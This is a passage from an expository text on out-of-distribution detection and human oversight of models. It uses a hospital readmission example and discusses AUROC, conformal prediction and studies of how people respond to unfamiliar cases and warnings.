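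The AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated several detectors with a perfect AUROC. In one, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images lay far apart, so almost any threshold would work. In another, the scores nearly touched, so a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticise the common practice of setting a new threshold for each collection of unfamiliar test images, because a detector in use needs one threshold for every image it receives.

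Papers therefore often report a second measure, FPR95, which researchers define in two ways. Some set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases and measure the share of familiar cases it also flags, which we can call false alarms at 95% detection. Others set it to pass 95% of familiar cases and measure the share of unfamiliar cases that also pass.

Neither meaning gives the chance that a flagged case is unfamiliar, which also depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar patients and 20% of the rest.

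| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar patients | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 familiar patients | 1,980 | 7,920 |
| All patients | 2,075 | 7,925 |

Only 95 of the 2,075 flags are correct, which is under 5%. The doctor would have to check about 22 flagged patients for each unfamiliar one she found, and she might soon start ignoring the flags. If 1,000 of the patients were unfamiliar, about 35% of the flags would be correct, although the detector would have the same AUROC and FPR95.

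The absence of a flag is more informative. Only five of the 7,925 unflagged patients are unfamiliar, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance that a patient is unfamiliar from 1% to about 0.06%. But being familiar doesn't guarantee that a patient is within the model's competence, and some unfamiliar patients, such as Patient B, may be within it.

### Whether a classifier can recognise what it never learned

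Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers test whether an input's features are unusual or its label is uncertain, which is not the same as testing whether it comes from a different distribution. These detectors use only the classifier's features and class probabilities. The classifier is trained to separate the classes it knows from each other, and training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else. An unfamiliar input can have much the same features as a familiar one, or get a confident label, while a familiar input can be ambiguous.

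Their cat-and-dog network, for example, may confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog if it has the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The readmission formula has a similar problem because it reduces six facts to one estimate of risk. Patient B, at 97, may have the same estimated risk as a 70-year-old who stayed in hospital longer. A score based only on that estimate would be the same for both patients, even though anyone reading their ages could see the difference.

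Li and colleagues tested this by training a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 54%. They also tested photographs containing several familiar objects at once. The networks' predictions for these were often uncertain, so scores based on uncertainty barely separated them from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of about 60%.

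Engineers have proposed several remedies, and Li and colleagues found problems with each.

- Training with examples of unfamiliar images, so that the network learns to be uncertain about them, improved detection on most of the tests. But it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten points, and those are images that a good model should handle.
- Adding an "anything else" class works if the examples in it resemble what turns up later. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters.
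- Training several networks and measuring their disagreement captures uncertainty due to limited data. With enough familiar data the networks come to agree, but unfamiliar inputs don't go away.
- Larger networks trained on more data learn richer features, but the improvement is slow on difficult images.

To estimate how much of the error comes from the features, researchers trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images and measured how well it could separate them. Even with features from their largest network, it fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test. Their description of this shortfall as irreducible is too strong, because the classifier can only draw a straight boundary through the features, and a curved one might do better. But a real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, and detectors did worse than this classifier.

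According to this argument, such detectors aren't guaranteed to catch a given unfamiliar input. They can still be useful because many unfamiliar inputs do produce unusual features, though how often this happens has to be measured.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most common test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder set of unfamiliar images from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They found 655 photographs that had a label from the 1,000 classes but showed something outside them, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. They then tried 21 detectors on a strong image classifier and reported the best result for each collection. The table gives some of the results, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images.

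| Unfamiliar images | Share the best detector missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked by hand to exclude familiar objects | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, also checked by hand | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

A detector can be almost perfect at detecting plants and still miss about two-thirds of the images that people had mistaken for familiar ones. If 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients were as hard to detect as these images, the detector would catch 35 and raise 495 false alarms.

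Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that learn from images and their captions, which can compare a photograph with any written name. They gave these models the 1,000 class names and a second list of other things the photograph might show, and flagged the photograph if it matched the second list better. When the second list contained lookalikes that a language model had suggested for each class, the best of these models missed 51% of the unfamiliar images. When it contained the correct names of the objects, the same model missed only 6%. Its features were therefore good enough to separate most of these images, although Li and colleagues' example of cats and dogs might suggest otherwise. But the model needed the correct names to do this, which supports their point that the best way to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on what those inputs are.

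Other recent results show the same gap between easy and hard cases. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) has an average AUROC of 97% on images clearly different from ImageNet's classes and 82% on similar ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lowers the average FPR95 to 39%, compared with 58% for the highest class probability, but on the hardest of its five collections it is 70%.

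No single detector works best in every case. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network trained in different ways, and none was best for all of them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the ranking also changes with how different the unfamiliar images are from the training images. They can predict a shortlist of good detectors from the geometry of a network's features, without any unfamiliar images. That may help engineers choose a detector, but someone still has to check how well the chosen detector works.

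A test of a detector can mislead if the model was trained on the kind of input the test treats as unfamiliar. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on office documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, and got an AUROC of 33%, much worse than guessing. The model's training data had included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91%.

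Hospital records are more like the readmission model's data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that some detectors could almost perfectly separate patients in one intensive-care database from those in another. But when they treated patients over 70 as familiar and younger ones as unfamiliar, the best AUROC was 52% in one database and 57% in the other. This may be because many younger patients have measurements similar to those of older ones, which would leave little to detect. If a hospital already knows that age matters, it should check age directly.

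A flag also gives the doctor little idea of what is wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that scores for quite different kinds of unfamiliar image overlap heavily. Data from a laboratory that has changed its units might get the same score as data from a patient with a rare disease, though the first problem needs a technician and the second a specialist.

### When detection can be learned at all

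Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a set of situations, each with a familiar distribution and an unfamiliar one. They call detection learnable if a single training method approaches the lowest achievable error in all of these situations as the number of familiar training cases grows. They prove that detection isn't learnable if the set includes every possible situation. Where familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, the best decision depends on how common each is, which can't be learned from training data that contain only familiar cases.

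Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can be unlearnable even if familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap and there is no fixed limit on how many training cases the method collects before it stops. Any finite set of training cases is consistent with infinitely many ways of dividing familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. If a new patient's haemoglobin falls between two values in the training data, it could be a value that familiar patients also have but that hasn't come up yet, or one that only unfamiliar patients have.

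Detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar cases are always at least a known distance apart. The detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training case and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as the training cases fill in the familiar region. If that region also has a limited size, one can calculate in advance how many training cases are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive learnability results for distributions with smooth densities.

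These theorems concern the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data are easier than that. Assuming a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is plausible for plants and household objects. The assumption fails for age in the readmission data, where familiar ages end at 90 and unfamiliar ones start at 91. Fang and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work in every setting.

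### Flagging likely errors instead

The doctor cares about unfamiliarity mainly as a sign that the label may be wrong. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a detector by how well it catches the model's errors. Even their simulated detector, which perfectly separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, missed many errors and rejected correct answers on altered images.

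They also compared six real detectors on two kinds of network, using 27 collections of unfamiliar or altered images. The detectors' ranking for catching unfamiliar images differed from their ranking for catching errors. One detector, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at catching unfamiliar images. An engineer who relied only on the usual tests, which measure how well detectors catch unfamiliar images, could therefore have picked the wrong one.

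One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a detector that uses these as examples of safe inputs will accept others like them. When they removed such images before drawing the boxes, the detectors caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the share of flags that were errors stayed at about 68%. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) examines the distinction between unfamiliar inputs and errors for systems that help aircraft land by camera.

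The highest class probability seems more useful for catching errors than for flagging unfamiliar inputs, because doubt about a label is a sign that the label may be wrong but a poor measure of unfamiliarity. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on class probabilities were the best at detecting misclassified familiar images, for both types of network they tested. A hospital might therefore want two scores, one for doubtful labels and one for unfamiliar inputs.

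### Guarantees and what they assume

Selective prediction uses a confidence score to decide when to use the model. The model labels a case if its confidence is above a threshold and defers it otherwise. For a language model, the score can be its own estimate of its chance of success. Coverage is the share of cases that get a label, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

Suppose the readmission model labels 1,000 patients and gets 200 wrong. Its confidence score is above the hospital's threshold for 600 patients, and 60 of those labels are wrong. The other 400 patients account for 140 errors. If the hospital uses only the labels above the threshold, coverage falls to 60% and the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. If it chose the threshold before looking at these patients, it can be 95% sure that the long-run error rate for such labels is below about 12%.

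This assurance holds only if future patients come from the same distribution as the 1,000. The flu example shows how it can fail. A model trained before the epidemic still gives a feverish patient an 83% chance of not having flu, but during the epidemic it is wrong about 63% of feverish patients. An OOD detector wouldn't flag these patients either, because their inputs look ordinary.

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the right label.

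1. Take 99 past patients whose outcomes are known and who were not in the training data. For each one, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new patient, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

A patient with a 15% chance of returning gets the set "low risk". A patient with a 40% chance gets both labels, so the doctor knows that the model can't rule out either one. The set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time if the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally likely. His number is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains his true outcome.

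The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model will produce many sets with both labels. But the guarantee does require exchangeability, which a change in the patients, the monitors or the disease can destroy. If only the mix of inputs has changed, statisticians can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones. They must know how much more or less common each kind of patient has become, and no weighting helps with Patient B if none of the past patients were over 90.

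The same reasoning can set the threshold for an OOD detector. Suppose the hospital pools a new patient's unfamiliarity score with those of 99 familiar patients and flags him only if his score is among the 5 highest. It will then flag at most about 5% of familiar patients, but this does not limit how many unfamiliar patients the detector will miss.

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all patients. If five patients in every 1,000 have had a recent transplant, the set could be wrong for all five and the hospital could still reach 90%. The hospital could run the procedure on transplant patients alone, but the intensive-care model's record contains only five of them. With n past patients, the rule for 90% sorts their numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. For five patients that position is six, but there are only five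 numbers, so the set has to include both labels every time. The hospital needs at least nine transplant patients before the method can rule out a label.

### Patient C's missing fact

None of these methods can account for Patient C's heart transplant last month, because the model's six inputs don't record it. The highest class probability, the Mahalanobis distance and the estimated density are all computed from those inputs, and any better score computed from them would have the same limitation. A threshold that flags Patient C would also flag every ordinary patient with the same inputs.

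If transplant patients had the same mix of ages, diagnoses and other inputs as everyone else, a detector would have an AUROC of exactly 50% for telling the two groups apart. In practice, transplant patients have probably had more hospital stays, so the detector might do slightly better, but only by detecting those extra stays.

The hospital could add a field for transplants, which would solve the problem for Patient C but not for the next patient whose decisive fact has no field. It could also run a detector on the full text of the notes. That detector could flag "transplant", but it would also flag many rare words unrelated to readmission, and most of its flags would be false alarms.

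## How well people recognise unfamiliar inputs

A doctor can look at the patient and read the notes, so she may notice an oddity that an OOD detector would miss because it works only on the inputs engineers give it. How reliably people notice such oddities depends partly on what they have learned from their work.

### What experts notice

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, although at first they can't say how. Other professionals have hunches that feel just as strong but are often wrong. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to explain the difference. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under great time pressure, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. They expected to disagree on many issues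 but found they agreed on most.

They concluded that a hunch deserves trust only if there are stable links between what people can observe and what happens next, and people have learned those links through practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who have seen many sick babies meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because share prices already reflect any useful public information. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may fail the second, even if they have fought many house fires.

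Most professionals meet the conditions for only part of their work. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe a company but worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. People struggle to tell where their own expertise ends, because a faulty hunch feels the same as a sound one. Confidence depends largely on how well the evidence fits together, and weak evidence can fit together very well. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will succeed may feel equally sure about whether its shares are cheap, which takes a different skill.

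Experts are better at noticing when something in front of them is odd. Some doctors realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness and start searching for the true diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein also observe that engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their field. They note that such professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

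But a doctor's sense of what is odd comes from her own patients, not from the model's training data. A doctor who specialises in old age would see nothing unusual about Patient B, although the model's training data included nobody over 90. A newly qualified doctor might find a disease surprising even though it is common in the training data. The overseer has to know which cases the developers trained the model on to recognise that a case is unfamiliar to it, and how well the model does on such cases to decide whether that matters.

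### Why overseers get so little feedback

The doctor can't easily learn this on the job, because unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose the readmission model is wrong about 20% of ordinary patients, and she has seen ten patients of some unusual kind. She should expect two errors if the model does no worse with them, and four if it is wrong twice as often. But by chance, a model with a 20% error rate makes four or more errors in ten cases about 12% of the time, and one with a 40% error rate makes two or fewer about 17% of the time. Ten such cases might take her years to collect, and she would still be unsure whether the model does worse with these patients.

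The feedback she does get can mislead her. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he gave them the disease. The nurse's visits can have the opposite effect, making a justified override look needless.

When people get little feedback on a model's performance, they look for other signs that it is good, such as whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports experiments in which this agreement affected how much people relied on a model. But such agreement is a poor guide to how the model will do on unfamiliar cases. The ward doctor will feel most confident about ordinary pneumonia patients, and the model's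 agreement with her about them is little evidence that it can handle a transplant patient. She would also come to trust a model that shared her mistakes.

### Young defendants and short biographies

In most experiments on people working with AI, the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, included cases unlike the training data. They recruited 1,296 people online for each of three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guessing which of five professions an online biography described.

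The models for the first two tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the third was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten with younger defendants or shorter biographies. Some participants decided alone, while others saw the model's prediction and the facts or words that had influenced it. The models' accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on the younger defendants and about seven on the shorter biographies. The table compares the participants who decided alone with the model on the same cases.

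| Task | Familiar cases: people alone | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people alone | Unfamiliar cases: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Help from the models made no measurable difference to people's accuracy on defendants, so the figures for people alone are a fair guide to how they did with help. With or without help, people did worse than the models on familiar cases in every task. They did about as well as the models on young defendants, but mainly because the models were much less accurate there than on familiar cases. Seeing the predictions made people more accurate about professions, but they would have done better still by accepting every prediction, even for short biographies.

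Participants also agreed with the models about ten points less often on young defendants than on older ones. Liu and colleagues think people seem to recognise that the model is more likely to be wrong about young defendants. But agreement also fell among participants who never saw a prediction. For them, agreement only meant that their answers happened to match the model's, so distrust of the model can't explain that drop.

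Lower accuracy accounts for some of it. If a model is right with probability a on a yes-or-no question, a person is right with probability h, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

ah + (1 − a)(1 − h).

With the figures for breaking release terms, this gives 54% for older defendants and 51% for younger ones, even though nobody has recognised an unfamiliar input. In the reoffending task, agreement with the model fell significantly in all three groups who decided without seeing its predictions, but in only one of the three groups who saw them. This is weak evidence that people were growing wary of the model.

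People agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies than on long ones, usually by less than two points. Liu and colleagues suggest that people rely on a model when the text is too short for them to be sure. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants who never saw a prediction also matched the model's correct answers more often on the short biographies.

The table also suggests that recognising an unfamiliar case would hardly have helped these participants. Someone who spotted every young defendant and ignored the model on those cases could expect to gain about one point of accuracy in the first task and lose more than one in the second. Ignoring the model on short biographies would have lowered accuracy by about eight points. Like Patient B, these biographies differ from the training cases, but following the model is still the better choice.

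Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance under covariate shift (a change in the inputs alone). According to a summary in Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, people relied on the model more on unfamiliar cases, where it did worse. Liu and colleagues describe the participants as aware of the shift. If so, knowing that the cases had changed was not enough to make them more careful. Relying on the model more may still be reasonable if people also find the unfamiliar cases harder, as they did with young defendants.

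### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used cases that, unlike a 22-year-old defendant, anyone could see were strange. Its 1,250 online participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a model that added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. After ten ordinary apartments, participants saw one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced both much too high.

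People who had the model's help were more accurate than people without it on the ordinary apartments, but less accurate on the real apartment with two bathrooms. They moved away from the model's price, but not far enough.

Some participants saw only the model's price, while others also saw the formula behind it. Those who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment, even though the formula showed that a third bathroom adds as much as a second. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

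Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. A display full of numbers may distract people from the apartment itself. Participants also had to guess the model's price before giving their own, and that guess may have influenced their estimate. Those who saw a formula with two features guessed the model's prices well, so they had a high figure in mind when they made their own estimate. People who saw no formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed its price too low, which happened to help their own estimates. Those who saw a formula with eight features guessed the model's prices worse than any other group, so distraction is the likelier explanation for them.

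A third experiment fits this account. About 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its prices. Seeing the model's formula made no difference to how far their revised estimates for the odd apartments were from the model's. They had already looked at each apartment without distraction, and they were starting from their own estimates.

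None of the 800 people in the fourth experiment had to guess the model's price. Both odd apartments had three bathrooms and one bedroom, and one had only 350 square feet. Half of the people saw a red message above each odd apartment that pointed out this unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. They moved further from the model's price than people who didn't see the message, by about a third of a standard deviation, calculated from the published test statistics. As before, among people who didn't see the message, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than those who didn't, by a similar amount.

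With the message, the harm from the formula disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, the gap was about half as large as without the message. This remaining gap could be due to chance, but the experiment is too small to show that the harm had gone. The message also both pointed out the oddity and told people to act on it. A message that only described the layout would be a better test of whether people had failed to notice it.

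The ward doctor could follow the order used in the third experiment and read Patient C's notes before she sees his label. That would make her more likely to notice the transplant. She should use this first reading to find facts the model lacks, not to form an estimate to average with the model's.

### Measuring recognition directly

Liu and colleagues measured how closely participants followed the model, as did Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Neither study asked participants whether a case resembled the training cases, and how closely people follow a model also depends on what they think of the case and of their own ability. A doctor who knows that Patient B is older than anyone in the training data, and also knows about the 200 follow-ups, should accept the label. Someone who measured only her agreement would wrongly conclude that she hadn't noticed that the patient was older than the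 training cases.

Researchers could test this more directly by telling doctors what the training data contain, then asking them to mark the patients who don't fit before they see any labels. Suppose ten of 100 patients don't fit, and a doctor marks seven of the ten and nine of the other 90. She has caught 70% of the unfamiliar patients with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the researchers could compare these rates with an OOD detector's. They could then show her the labels and see whether she trusts them less for the patients she marked, and whether this makes her more accurate. If her accuracy doesn't improve, they could tell from her marks whether she had failed to recognise the unfamiliar patients or had recognised them and misjudged the model.

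Results also depend on who the participants are. People recruited online have no experience of bail decisions and get no feedback on them, so under Kahneman and Klein's conditions we have no reason to expect them to be good at spotting unusual defendants. Pricing apartments is more familiar, but few people do it often. A radiologist who has read thousands of X-rays might be much better at recognising an unusual image, though she would not have similar experience of the model's mistakes.

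### How doctors respond to alerts

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists and four other physicians to check 26 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, with suggestions from an AI system. Some of the images looked like X-rays of children, which can be a problem for a model trained on adult X-rays. For some of these, an alert warned that the image was unlike the training data.

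Four of the eight doctors said they disregarded the suggestion because of the alert. All four non-radiologists wanted such alerts in future, but only one radiologist did. The researchers suspect that the radiologists were less interested because they already relied less on the AI. One doctor found it useful to know that the model had seen few children. Another called it a nuisance for an AI to make excuses, and a third thought the system's confidence figure was enough. Most of the doctors saw no use in an extended alert that showed examples of typical training images.

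Eight people are too few to show whether the alert made anyone more accurate. The alert was also a mock-up, and the childlike images came from the model's training dataset, so they were not actually unfamiliar to it. The doctors showed some ability to catch strange output without help. When the system highlighted areas outside the lungs as its reason for suspecting pneumonia, they often dismissed the highlighting, with or without an alert.

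In a larger study, Radensky and colleagues gave 33 radiologists alerts about unusually high or low confidence, but the alerts did not improve their accuracy. The paper also cites an experiment by Suresh and colleagues, in which information about a model's training data made people less likely to follow wrong advice on abnormal images but did not make them more accurate. This can happen if people replace a wrong suggestion with another wrong answer, or if they also reject correct suggestions.

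A numerical score may be easier to use than an alert. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park and colleagues (2021) converted a detector's output into a confidence score for each medical prediction. Participants relied on predictions with high scores and disregarded those with low ones. Whether people should use the scores this way depends on how often the low-scoring predictions are wrong.

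### Practising on the model's mistakes

Training could prepare overseers for difficult cases. One approach is to teach people about machine learning in general, the subject of Chiang and Yin (2022), *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. Another is to let them practise with the model they will use.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested the second approach with 234 people, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI system classified each review and highlighted the words that had most influenced its classification. Some participants did a debugging exercise with eight reviews. They corrected misleading highlights, judged whether the classification was right, and then found out what they had missed. The researchers hoped the exercise would teach people when to trust the system.

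After the exercise, participants relied on the system less, but they were no better at estimating how well it performed, or at relying on it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early made people underestimate it, and that overestimating their own ability may have made this worse.

The choice of practice cases probably contributed. The model's verdict was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews, which were chosen to show participants both its strengths and its weaknesses. But in earlier studies of fake reviews, which Liu and colleagues cite for comparison, models were right about 87% of the time and people alone about 51%. Participants who took the practice cases as a fair sample would have thought the model was right only about half the time. A hospital that trained doctors mainly on the readmission model's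 failures would risk the same result. It would have to tell them how common each kind of failure is, and how often doctors do better than the model.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, choose the practice cases more systematically. People solve a set of selected examples and get help generalising from them, so that they learn where the model is strong and where it is weak. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose telling people directly how a system performs on particular subgroups. An overseer judging Patient B's case might then read that the model was right for 158 of 200 patients over 90, which would be more useful than reading that she is unusually old.

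Both methods depend on someone having already found the groups where the model does badly. They could teach a doctor to be careful with transplant patients if the hospital has checked the model on enough of them, but they can't include examples of a kind of patient the hospital has never seen, or a kind whose distinguishing fact isn't recorded. For those patients, the doctor would need a general habit of asking what information the model lacks, and practice on known failures may or may not encourage that habit.

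### Warnings that a case is unusual

The largest measured benefits come from warnings at the moment of decision. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an algorithm's predictions when some cases resemble the training data and others don't. Ideally, people would adjust predictions slightly for familiar cases and more for unfamiliar ones. The researchers expected the adjustments for the two kinds of case to be too similar.

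In an online experiment, people who faced a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases made estimates that were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who faced only one kind. They made the sort of mistake that comes from applying one average adjustment to every case. Suppose an algorithm's sales forecasts are 2 units too low for ordinary products and 20 too low for unusual ones, and both kinds are equally common. Adding 11 to every forecast is right on average, but each forecast is then wrong by 9. Someone who handled only one kind of product could find the right adjustment for it.

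In a second experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested two kinds of message. A warning that a case had values unlike the training data reduced people's average distance from the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement saying that a case was like the training data reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. If these participants started out as far off as those in the first experiment, the ones who got both messages would still have been about 24% to 41% further off than people who faced only one kind of case. The messages also helped in a third experiment, which included cases just outside the training range.

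These results support the idea that people often fail to tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones on their own, but can respond sensibly once someone tells them which cases are unfamiliar. This is more encouraging than the debugging results and agrees with the experiment on odd apartments. But the unfamiliar cases in these experiments needed larger adjustments, so the warnings moved people's judgments in the right direction. A warning about Patient B's age would be just as accurate, but it might lead the doctor to override a correct label.

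Real warnings are also less accurate. The hospital detector described earlier raised 2,075 flags, of which only 95 were for unfamiliar patients. The 1,980 false flags would cancel the benefit of the correct ones if each did about a twentieth as much harm as a correct flag did good. They could do harm by prompting needless overrides or by taking up time the doctor needs for other patients.

An endorsement carries a different risk. Software that checked Patient C's six facts would endorse his case, and the doctor might then see no reason to open his notes. A safer message would list the six facts the software had compared and leave the doctor to consider what else might matter.

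## Judging the limits of general-purpose language models

The readmission model does one job with six inputs. Suppose the hospital also gives the ward doctor a large language model, trained on a vast amount of text and able to respond to almost any written request. In one morning she asks it to summarise a patient's notes, convert a dose from one steroid to another, and explain a letter from a hospital in Portugal. Each time she has to decide whether to rely on the answer.

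She could see that Patient B was older than anyone in the readmission model's training data, but she has no similar check for a general-purpose language model. Developers seldom publish the training text, and nobody could read it all if they did. The text also covers so many subjects that almost any request resembles some of it. It probably doesn't contain this letter, but it contains plenty of Portuguese and plenty of medical letters, so whether the letter counts as familiar depends on how she describes it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector wouldn't settle the question, because someone would have to choose which cases it treats as familiar.

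A model's record is also hard to use for judging whether it can handle a particular case. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. An overseer who knows only that average has to assume that the model is as likely to solve the hardest problem as the easiest.

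People tend to judge whether a language model can do a task by how hard the task looks to them. This is human projection, the assumption that the same tasks are hard or easy for people and AI systems. It is a natural assumption to make about a program that writes like a person.

### Forecasts that follow human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested for projection with school mathematics. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the adults, and its success was unrelated to how difficult the problems were for the adults. It missed roughly a fifth of the problems that almost everyone got right and roughly a fifth of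 those that most people got wrong.

Another 911 people each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right, with a small payment for accuracy. Their estimates fell by 0.32 percentage points for each additional percentage point of adults who got a problem wrong, so they were about 19 points lower for a problem that 80% of adults got wrong than for one that 20% got wrong. On average, they expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

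A separate group's forecasts about a randomly chosen person fell twice as steeply as the forecasts about ChatGPT. People may only half project human difficulty onto AI, but forecasters also had a higher initial opinion of ChatGPT's mathematics than of a person's, which would flatten the slope too. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of forecasters who were most optimistic about people, the slope was 0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

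Projection also affects what people learn from watching a system at work. Suppose a strong pupil gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 20%. The weak pupil is four times as likely as the strong one to miss an easy problem (20% against 5%), but only twice as likely to miss a hard one (80% against 40%). A mistake on an easy problem is therefore a stronger sign of weakness than a mistake on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem is a stronger sign of ability than a success on an easy one.

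ChatGPT 3.5 was as likely to miss an easy problem as a hard one, but people still judged it by the difficulty of the problems it solved or missed, as they reasonably would a pupil. They raised their forecast of its success on another problem more after seeing it solve one of the hardest problems than after seeing it solve one of the easiest. They also lowered their forecast more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

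Parents reacted similarly to Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All of these answers were useless, but some were close to the subject. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Among parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odd ones. Yet other parents had rated most of Dewey's answers very useful, and an odd mistake was no better evidence of a bad chatbot than an understandable one.

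### All or nothing

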